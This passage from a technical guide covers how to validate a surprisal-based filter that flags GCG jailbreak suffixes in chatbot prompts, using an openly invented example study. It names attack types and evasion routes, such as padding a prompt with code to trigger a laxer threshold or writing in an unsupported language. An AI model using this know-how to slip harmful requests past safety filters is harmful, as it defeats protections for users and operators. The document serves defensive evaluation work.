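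These AUROCs pool all the languages and models, so the ranking compares a German claim by Gemma with an English claim by Llama. This is a tougher test of a common scale than averaging separate AUROCs, and it gives some evidence that entropy carries over. But pooling could also inflate entropy's AUROC, because the share of answers with at least one false claim ranged from 38% for Llama 3.2 in English to 87% for Gemma in German. If Gemma also had higher entropy in general, the AUROC would partly reflect differences between Gemma and the other models, rather than between true and false claims.

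Dentan and colleagues report that current methods did better in English. They attribute this to the separate model that SAR and CCP use, which was optimised for English. Both methods did especially poorly in Spanish. Entropy uses no such model, so that explanation doesn't apply to it. The study also doesn't test whether a threshold set in one language works in another, and all four of its languages use the Latin alphabet, so its results offer little guidance for a filter that handles Arabic or Chinese.

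### Short answers and written-out reasoning

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. How well the methods worked depended on both the task and the way of answering, so their performance can change even when the questions stay the same. The best overall were Deg and EigV, which sample several answers and measure how much they agree.

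Reasoning before the answer could disrupt a token-level score. In the earlier request to convert 9 stone to kilos, a model that answers directly may spread its probability over several numbers, which gives "126" a high surprisal. If it first writes "9 × 14 = 126", the final "126" repeats what came before and has almost no surprisal, although it is just as wrong.

Averaging over the reasoning tokens as well as the answer dilutes the signal. If three answer tokens average 2 nats and 200 reasoning tokens average 0.3, the overall mean is 0.33. A threshold of 1 nat would flag the answer tokens on their own but miss the full response. The uncertainty may still be visible at the step where the model chose to multiply by 14, but a detector would have to measure it there.

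Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores. A threshold set on a small model would flag fewer of a larger model's answers. That would be appropriate if the larger model made correspondingly fewer mistakes, which lower scores alone don't show.

### Patterns of surprisal in unseen domains

The best evidence that surprisal can carry over to new text comes from detecting machine-written passages. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) presents DivEye, a detector that computes nine statistics from GPT-2's surprisals. Four are the mean, variance, skewness and tail weight of their distribution, and the other five describe how surprisal changes from one token to the next. A small classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts combines them.

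If a new domain raises every token's surprisal by the same amount, the mean changes but this design's other eight statistics don't. Real domains differ in more complicated ways, but a detector that relies on variation should depend less on a domain's baseline surprisal than one that relies on the average.

The researchers tested DivEye on MAGE, a benchmark with texts from many domains and models:

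| Test | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of DivEye | Human texts DivEye wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many domains and models, none held out | 0.67 | 0.88 | 26% |
| Unseen model (BLOOM-7B) | 0.59 | 0.86 | 25% |
| Unseen domain (creative writing) | 0.74 | 0.97 | 5% |
| Unseen domains and models | 0.66 | 0.87 | 30% |

DivEye still ranked texts well in the unseen domain, creative writing. That domain may be an easy one, since entropy also did best there. But DivEye reached 0.99 when it was trained and tested only on creative writing, so leaving that domain out of training seems to have lowered its score only slightly. The last row is less certain, because the paper gives the same DivEye figures for a test on paraphrased text.

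The experiments don't show that a threshold carries over. Basani and Chen chose the most favourable threshold for each test, and DivEye still flagged a quarter or more of the human texts in three of the four tests. A school that used DivEye on essays from an unfamiliar source would have to choose a threshold without knowing which one was best.

Some domains were also harder than others, even with training examples. On a separate collection of texts by five commercial models, DivEye's AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00 for essays but 0.75 to 0.96 for code. The strict syntax of code may leave less room for human and machine writing to differ. The researchers also report good results in Chinese, but they used a Chinese version of GPT-2 to score the text. The statistics can therefore work in another language with a suitable scoring model, but this result doesn't show that one scoring model can serve both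 languages.

### What each remedy needs

The simplest remedy is to set a threshold for each domain. In the invented example, thresholds of 3.43 nats for refund requests and 4.73 for clinical notes would each flag 1% of harmless prompts and 57% of attacks. Setting the thresholds requires only harmless prompts from each domain, but measuring how many attacks they catch also requires example attacks from each domain.

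The samples needn't be enormous, but small ones leave a lot of uncertainty. If a team collects 100 harmless prompts from a domain and sets the threshold at the highest score, the false positive rate on new prompts will average about 1%, but it could plausibly be as high as 3%. For a rare language or a new product, the team may not be able to collect even 100 prompts.

Separate thresholds can equalise false alarms without equalising detection. If the clinical notes had a standard deviation of 0.8 nats instead of 0.4, a threshold that flagged 1% of them would catch only 14% of the attacks. The filter must also recognise each prompt's domain, and attackers can exploit that. If code has a higher threshold than conversation, an attacker could add a few lines of code to a prompt so that the higher threshold applies. Judging each part of the prompt by its own domain's threshold would help, but the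 filter would then need a reliable way to divide the prompt.

A background model needs much more text. The team has to train or fine-tune one model on harmless material from the domain, then obtain a second model to compare it with. Ren and colleagues create the background model's training data by corrupting the original data, so they don't need to collect a second dataset. But they chose the amount of corruption using examples of unfamiliar data, different from those in the final test. They show that simulated examples can work when no real ones are available. Before using the whole approach to filter prompts, the team would need to test it on text, including prompts that mix specialist and everyday language.

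The remaining option is for the filter to abstain on text from unfamiliar domains. Arora and colleagues argue that abstaining suits settings such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction can have serious consequences. Abstaining requires harmless samples only from the domains the filter supports, but it also requires a detector for text from other domains. Perplexity could be that detector, but it would miss repetitive text and many semantic shifts, and it would reject the business reviews that the classifier handled well.

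The team must also decide what happens to a prompt when the filter abstains. If the system lets it through unchecked, attackers can get past the filter by writing in an unsupported language. Sending it to a slower classifier avoids this if that classifier works in the language. Testing whether it does requires labelled attacks and harmless prompts in that language. Refusing the prompt needs no further data but would shut out people whose language or dialect is missing from the team's samples.

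## How to design and report a validation study

Suppose a company's chatbot receives a million prompts a day. A fast safety check already runs on every prompt, and the safety team wants to use S2 to choose which prompts to also send to a slower, more accurate classifier. The study below would help the team decide whether to do this. The company, its traffic, and the study's thresholds, counts and results are invented, but the statistical calculations are real.

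### The protocol

Before anyone scores the test prompts, the team writes down its plan and publishes a dated copy:

| Decision | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Send flagged prompts to the slower classifier, and never refuse a prompt because of S2 alone |
| Threat | A suffix made by GCG at the end of a user's prompt |
| Label | Positive if the team added a suffix, negative otherwise |
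| Score | The highest mean S2 in any 20 consecutive tokens |
| False alarm limit | For every pair of scoring model and domain, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of harmless prompts flagged is below 1% |
| Detection limit | For every pair, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of suffixes caught is above 85% |
| Added value | S2 catches more suffixes than windowed perplexity, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero |

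The last three rows give the acceptance rule. The 1% limit follows from the intended use, because the slower classifier can handle 10,000 extra prompts a day. If a flag led to a refusal, the limit would have to be much lower, since attacks are rare and most flags would be false alarms. The 85% limit is a judgement about how much protection would justify running the filter.

Medical researchers have long studied diagnostic tests in a similar way. They typically compare the results of an index test with a reference standard for some target condition, as *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* explains. Here the index test is S2, the target condition is the presence of a suffix, and the reference standard is the team's record of where it added one.

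Writing the rule first stops the team from choosing whichever version of the metric happened to work. If the team tried 20 useless versions and each had an independent 5% chance of looking useful, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The team can still explore other versions, but it should label the results as exploratory and test those versions on new prompts.

### Crossing models with domains

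The study uses six model families, which could be GPT-2, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. Two sizes of Llama with the same tokenizer and similar training data would count as one family. The results are invented, so the letters A to F stand for the families from here on.

There are eight domains, and every model scores every prompt in all of them, which gives 48 pairs. The team uses four families and five domains for development and keeps the rest for testing:

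| | Five development domains | Three held-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| Families A to D | 20 pairs | 12 pairs |
| Families E and F | 10 pairs | 6 pairs |

The pattern of failures in this grid helps explain why the metric fails. If it fails for family F in every domain, that family's scores probably run on a different scale. If it fails on poetry for every family, poetry probably has a high baseline. Failure in only one pair would suggest an interaction between that family and domain, which the team could miss if it tested each model on only some of the domains.

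The study also includes several kinds of unusual text. Following the assumption-first method of Pratap and colleagues' audit, the team predicts what S2 will do with each:

| Kind of text | Prediction | Part of the acceptance rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix made by GCG | S2 catches most | Yes |
| Optimised suffix designed to read fluently | S2 misses most | No |
| Role-play jailbreak written by a person | S2 flags about as many as it flags harmless prompts | No |
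| Ordinary request with its words shuffled | Surprisal rises much more than S2 | No |
| Request containing an under-trained token | The result depends on the scoring model's tokenizer | No |

The role-play jailbreaks are a useful control. If S2 flagged 30% of them, the team would have reason to suspect that the metric was responding to something other than improbable text, such as the subject of the request.

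### Harmless prompts that are hard to score

The development domains are everyday questions, customer-service chats, code, prompts with rare names and prompts with typing errors. The held-out domains are clinical notes, poetry and writing by people learning English. Each domain has its own 3,000 harmless test prompts, because we would learn almost nothing about how the metrics perform on poetry from 50 poems mixed into a large set of everyday questions.

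These texts are difficult for different reasons. Code contains long identifiers and random-looking keys, which can produce a run of improbable tokens much as a suffix does. A rare name usually affects only a few tokens, but a guest list could fill a whole window. Poets choose unusual words and word order. Learners of English may use the wrong preposition or article where the model is confident about the right one, and S2 rises most in those places.

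Where possible, the prompts should come from real users who have agreed to their use. Randomly swapping letters produces typing errors that people rarely make, and asking a language model to imitate a learner produces text that may be too easy for another language model to predict. For rare names, the team can also make matched pairs by replacing "Emma" with "Saoirse" in an ordinary prompt, so that any change in the score must come from the name.

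The attack prompts must also match the domain, or the study will partly measure the difference in topic. For each domain, the team writes harmful requests in the same style as the harmless prompts and scores each request with and without a suffix. S2 should flag only the version with the suffix.

The team makes 300 suffixes for the test and another 100 for development, each in a separate run of GCG. Alon and Kamfonas needed 50 hours for 67 requests, or about 45 minutes each, so 400 runs at that rate would take about 300 hours. Making new suffixes for each domain would take several times longer, so the team uses the same 300 in all eight domains. Some suffixes will be appended to requests they weren't optimised for and may not work, so the team should also report results for only the prompts that made the chatbot comply.

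Some "harmless" prompts will be mislabelled, so two reviewers should check a random sample from each domain without seeing any scores. Checking only the prompts that S2 flagged would bias the result, because each correction could only remove a false alarm.

### What S2 has to beat

The team compares S2 with several simpler scores, because a high detection rate alone doesn't show that S2 was needed. It uses the same development data, the same amount of tuning and the same limit on false alarms for every score.

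| Comparison | What it would mean if it did as well as S2 |
|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity | Subtracting entropy adds nothing |
| Mean entropy in the same window | The model's uncertainty is enough, whichever tokens occurred |
| Surprisal minus entropy, in nats | Dividing by log\|V\| adds nothing |
| Word frequency | Context adds nothing, because rare words are enough |
| Prompt length | The attack prompts differ from the harmless ones in length |
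| A detector trained on suffixes | S2's only advantage is that it needs no labelled attacks |

Raw surprisal isn't in the table because its mean over a window is the logarithm of the window's perplexity, so mean surprisal and perplexity flag the same prompts. The team instead compares raw surprisal with S2 on single tokens, measuring how well each ranks suffix tokens above request tokens.

The third row matters only because the team applies one threshold to six models with different vocabularies. The study can show whether the division makes the threshold transfer better or worse between models.

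The trained detector learns from the 100 development suffixes. The team should also test it on the fluent suffixes, because a detector can do well by learning patterns specific to one attack algorithm. In a further test, the detector receives S2 as an extra input. If detection doesn't improve, S2 adds nothing beyond what the detector could already learn from the text.

Every detector scores the same attacks, which makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing such differences item by item. When scores don't vary from run to run, his formula for the number of independent items needed is

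n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ω² / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and ω² is the variance of the difference on a single item. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, with a 5% chance of a false positive.

Suppose that S2 catches 95% of suffixes and windowed perplexity catches 90%. If S2 catches 7% that perplexity misses, and perplexity catches 2% that S2 misses, then ω² is 0.0875 and the team needs about 275 suffixes. Testing the two scores on separate sets of suffixes would require about 430 for each.

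### Setting the threshold once

The team chooses the threshold using separate harmless prompts from the 20 development pairs. For each pair, it finds the S2 value that 0.3% of these prompts exceed, then takes the highest of the 20 values, which is 0.31 in the invented study. This threshold is plausible for GPT-2 because it lies between the centres of the box plots in *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, which are about −0.2 for tokens in the requests and about 0.5 for tokens in the suffixes.

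The threshold, the window length and the treatment of short prompts then stay fixed for all 48 pairs. The team doesn't adjust them for family E when its scores look low, or for poetry when it produces many false alarms. Such adjustments might improve the filter, but the study would no longer test whether the threshold transfers.

Success on two new families would be limited evidence about other families. Even if the team had drawn E and F at random from all model families, two passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. At that rate, the chance of two passes would still be about 5% (0.22²). The conclusion should therefore name the models and domains in the study.

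*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction for ordinary benchmarks between a model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider confidence interval because it also accounts for the choice of questions. For S2, the choice of models and domains adds uncertainty in the same way, and scoring more prompts with the same six models doesn't reduce it.

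### Counting prompts instead of tokens

Tokens from the same prompt tend to have similar scores because one author wrote them about one subject, and because an unusual opening affects the predictions that follow. Treating the tokens as independent makes the results look far more precise than they are.

Suppose the team wants to estimate an average over tokens, such as the share of harmless tokens that S2 flags. If N tokens come from prompts with m tokens each, and the correlation between two tokens in the same prompt is ρ, the number of independent tokens that would give equal precision is

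N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

For 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens with a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 20.8, so the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 4,800 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignored the correlation would be about 4.6 times too narrow. Doubling the prompt length to 200 tokens raises this effective number only to about 4,900, while doubling the number of prompts raises it to about 9,600.

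Miller gives a formula that estimates the effect directly from the data. If s_i is the score of item i, s̄ the mean score and n the number of items, the corrected standard error is

SE = √( SE_naive² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

The sums run over every pair of items within each group c. If items in a group tend to be above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

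Miller measured this with Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which repeats each question in many languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. The correction can therefore be large or negligible, so the team has to measure it on its own data.

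For quantities such as AUROC, the team can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 3,000 harmless prompts at random from the 3,000 in the domain, allowing repeats.
2. Keep each prompt whole, with all its tokens and its scores from all six models.
3. Draw the attacks in the same way and recalculate the result.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

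The team sometimes needs to draw groups larger than a single prompt. Each of the 300 suffixes appears in all eight domains, so the 2,400 attack prompts contain only 300 independent suffixes. When the team compares detectors across domains, it should draw each suffix together with all eight of its prompts. Similarly, if 40 doctors wrote the 3,000 clinical notes, it should draw each doctor together with all of that doctor's notes. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations of language models, provides established statistical methods for paired and grouped data.

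### Confidence bounds for rare errors

The bootstrap fails when a filter makes no mistakes. If none of the 3,000 harmless prompts raises an alarm, no resampled set contains one either, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

The usual formula for confidence intervals, based on the central limit theorem, also gives intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and the corrected formula that Miller recommends for grouped questions gave intervals that were too narrow when samples were small. For grouped data, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tested.

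This disagreement is partly about sample size. Miller relies on a large number of questions, while Bowyer and colleagues are concerned with benchmarks of up to a few hundred. Their warning applies even to a study with 3,000 harmless prompts per domain if it contains only ten false alarms, or prompts by only 40 doctors.

When the observed false alarm rate is near zero, the team can calculate an exact upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 3,000 gives p ≈ 0.1%, the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no false alarms.

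The Clopper–Pearson method extends this to any number of false alarms. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. For an acceptance rule, the extra width seems justified because the method guarantees at least the stated confidence. With 3,000 harmless prompts, the filter can raise at most 20 false alarms if the upper bound has to stay below 1%. With 300 suffixes, it must catch at least 266 for the lower bound to exceed 85%.

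### Judging by the worst pair

The invented results for the six pairs in which both the model and the domain are new are:

| Domain | Family | False alarms in 3,000 | Upper bound | Suffixes caught of 300 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | E | 8 | 0.5% | 287 | 93% |
| Clinical notes | F | 11 | 0.6% | 284 | 92% |
| Poetry | E | 9 | 0.5% | 288 | 94% |
| Poetry | F | 14 | 0.7% | 281 | 91% |
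| Learners' English | E | 6 | 0.4% | 285 | 92% |
| Learners' English | F | 270 | 9.9% | 286 | 93% |

With family F, the filter flags 9% of the prompts by people learning English, so the study fails.

A pooled AUROC would have hidden this failure. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the filter catches 95% of suffixes in every pair but flags 0.3% of harmless prompts in the first five pairs and 9% in the last. The pooled AUROC is then 0.996. The threshold is too low for the last pair, but even that pair has an AUROC of 0.98, because nearly all suffixes still score higher than nearly all learners' prompts.

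The pooled false alarm rate could hide it too. If the other 42 pairs averaged 0.2%, the rate over all 48 would be 0.4%, well within the limit, even though the filter would send one group of users to extra checks about 40 times as often as everyone else.

A study that requires all 48 pairs to pass needs no correction for multiple testing. If the true rate of false alarms is 1% or more in any pair, that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the study has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing on false alarms. However, a good filter can easily fail. With a true rate of 0.5% in every pair, each pair would pass 92% of the time, but all 48 would pass only about 2% of the time if they were independent. With a true rate of 0.3%, all 48 would pass about 98% of the time, so the team aimed for 0.3% when it set the threshold.

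A statistical model can help explain the results. For example, a generalised linear mixed model estimates how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST demonstrates this method on ordinary benchmarks and calls it promising. In one of its examples, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, but their performance varied more between questions on one task and within questions on the other. A similar statistical model could separate the effects of scoring model, domain and prompt on false alarms.

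A mixed model would be a poor basis for the acceptance decision, though, because it usually estimates each pair partly from the others, which pulls extreme results towards the average. That can improve the estimates overall, but it makes the extreme results, which the team most needs to see, look less extreme.

After a failure, the team might want to drop family F or raise the threshold. Either change could be sensible, but the team would have chosen it using the test results, so they need fresh prompts to test it. Excluding learners' prompts would be harder to justify, because the chatbot would have to recognise them first and would still need another way to protect the service.

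### Testing whether high scores mark confusing tokens

The acceptance rule applies to suffixes. The S2 post also suggests that values near 1 mark "confusing" tokens. Testing that claim requires a separate experiment with a label based on the protected model's behaviour.

The team could choose 200 tokens with an S2 above 0.9 from harmless questions with known answers. They could match each to a token with an S2 near zero, a similar word frequency and a similar position in its prompt. Someone who can't see the scores would then replace each token with another that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "Emma" for "Saoirse". If high S2 indicates confusion, replacing the high-scoring tokens should reduce the model's errors more than replacing the others.

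The team should collect several answers to each version. Miller gives an example with 198 questions in which taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. The team should use the temperature its users get.

If the two groups show the same change in errors, S2 could still be a good detector of suffixes, but the team would have to drop the word "confusing" from its description of the scale.

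### A test by people who know the metric

Attackers can adapt to a filter, so the protocol should require a test by people who didn't develop the filter but know its scoring model, window and threshold, as well as the other safety checks. The team should set the testers' time, computing budget and number of attempts in advance.

An attempt succeeds only if the prompt scores low enough to pass the filter and still makes the protected chatbot comply with a harmful request. The study should report the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, because a real attacker can try more than once. It should also report results for each tester, since ten successes by one skilled person are different evidence from one success each by ten people.

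The published report should include the budget, the rules and the success rate. The team should share working prompts only with the people who need them to fix the system.

The acceptance rule for this test depends on the other layers. Here the slower classifier reads only flagged prompts, so the fast check alone has to stop any attack that gets past S2. The team should test both S2 alone and the whole system this way.

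### What the report should contain

Two checklists from other fields cover much of what readers need. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives minimum reporting criteria for studies of AI in medical diagnosis. Many of its items apply to S2 with little change, and the numbers in the last column below come from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

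| Item | What to record | Related STARD-AI item |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name, version and size, and whether it is a base or chat model | 13 |
| Tokenizer | Version, and the vocabulary size used in log\|V\| | 13, 15a |
| Template | System prompt, special tokens, and the treatment of very short or long prompts | 14 |
| Numerical precision | Number format of the weights and of the probability calculation | 15a |
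| Logarithm | Base used for surprisal and entropy | 15a |
| Combining rule | How token scores become one score per prompt | 15a |
| Threshold | Its value, the data it came from, and whether the team fixed it in advance | 15c |
| Labels | Who made them, what they could see, and how often they agreed | 12, 16a–c, 17b |
| Sample | The planned number of prompts and the reason for it | 22 |
| Results | Counts and confidence bounds for every pair of model and domain | 21, 30, 31 |
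| Failures | Examples of errors, failed pairs and abandoned analyses | 23 |
| Code and scores | Where others can get them, with any restrictions | 40a, 40b |

Truncation and numerical precision can both affect the results. The S2 post removed tokens from the start of prompts longer than 1,024 tokens so that they would fit GPT-2. Removing them from the end would have deleted the suffixes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, logits between 16 and 32 are rounded to multiples of 0.125. This rounding is small compared with the surprisal of a suffix, but it can move a prompt across the threshold if it was already close.

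S2 is the same in any logarithm base, as long as surprisal, entropy and log|V| all use that base. If they mix bits and nats, the scores will be wrong but might still look reasonable. A threshold on surprisal itself changes with the base, so 5 nats becomes about 7.2 bits.

The second checklist, *REFORMS* (2024), covers any research that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences agreed on its 32 questions, in response to widespread problems with validity, reproducibility and generalisability. STARD-AI fits this study more closely because it is specifically for tests that detect a condition. REFORMS would be more useful for the trained detector, or for a study that used S2 to draw scientific conclusions about language.

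A checklist makes omissions easier to see but doesn't prevent them. In one completed copy of the STARD-AI checklist, the researchers gave a location in their paper for most items but left blank the entries for sample size, error analysis, protocol, and data and code. Sample size applies to every study, though some of the other items may not have applied to theirs.

The conclusion should be as narrow as the evidence. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond a benchmark's intended scope, according to ExecutiveGov. If a later version of the study passed, a suitable conclusion might be that, with these five scoring models and eight kinds of English text, the filter caught over 85% of GCG suffixes and flagged under 1% of harmless prompts. The claim "S2 detects jailbreaks"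 would be too broad.

### A silent trial on live traffic

Test prompts can differ from real ones in unexpected ways. In a March 2026 report, researchers at NIST call pre-deployment evaluations valuable but see a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. If the study of the S2 filter succeeds, the next step would be a silent trial, in which the filter scores live prompts and records its decisions but doesn't act on them.

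The trial could last four weeks and measure the flag rate for each language, product and customer group, as well as the delay that scoring adds at busy times. If only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, almost every flag is a false alarm, so the flag rate is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. The team should calculate the estimate's uncertainty by resampling users instead of prompts, because one programmer may send hundreds of similar pieces of code.

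Reviewers would also read random samples of flagged and unflagged prompts, mixed together so that they don't know which were flagged. Because live prompts can contain private information, the company has to decide beforehand what reviewers may see and how long it will keep the records.

The trial can't measure the detection rate well. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the filter misses one attack in ten, only about one prompt in 100,000 is a missed attack. Reviewers who read 3,000 unflagged prompts would probably find none. The team can instead add copies of known attacks to the trial's data stream and check that the filter flags them. This tests whether the software works in its real setting, and could reveal, for instance, that another component cuts off the ends of long prompts before scoring.

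Attackers also have no reason to adapt to a filter that does nothing, so a month without problems is weak evidence about what will happen after launch. The protocol should state in advance which results would stop the launch, such as a flag rate above 1% in any large group of users. If the trial succeeds, the company can first turn the filter on for a small share of traffic.

### When to test again

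A result applies to the system that the team tested. Different changes call for different amounts of new work:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New scoring model, tokenizer or chat template | The full study for that model |
| New number format or software for running the model | Scores for a stored set of prompts |
| New language, product or group of customers | Tests with harmless prompts and attacks from that domain |
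| New version of the protected chatbot | Tests with new suffixes, and the test by people who know the metric |
| New attack algorithm | Tests with its attacks, including after the other safety checks |
| Flags lead to refusals | A new acceptance rule and the full study |

The stored prompts let the team check small changes with little effort. The team keeps a few thousand from the original study, including many that scored close to the threshold, and scores them again after every software update. If any flags have changed, the team should find out why before the update goes live.

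Traffic can also change while the system stays the same. For example, a school might start using the chatbot for language lessons, or a new slang term might spread. The team should therefore keep monitoring flag rates for each group and repeat the review of sampled prompts at fixed intervals.

A change in what a flag does is the most demanding. Suppose the company later wants S2 to refuse prompts by itself and will accept one false alarm per 10,000 harmless prompts. To show that S2 meets this limit, the team would need at least 30,000 harmless prompts from each domain, even if none raised an alarm.
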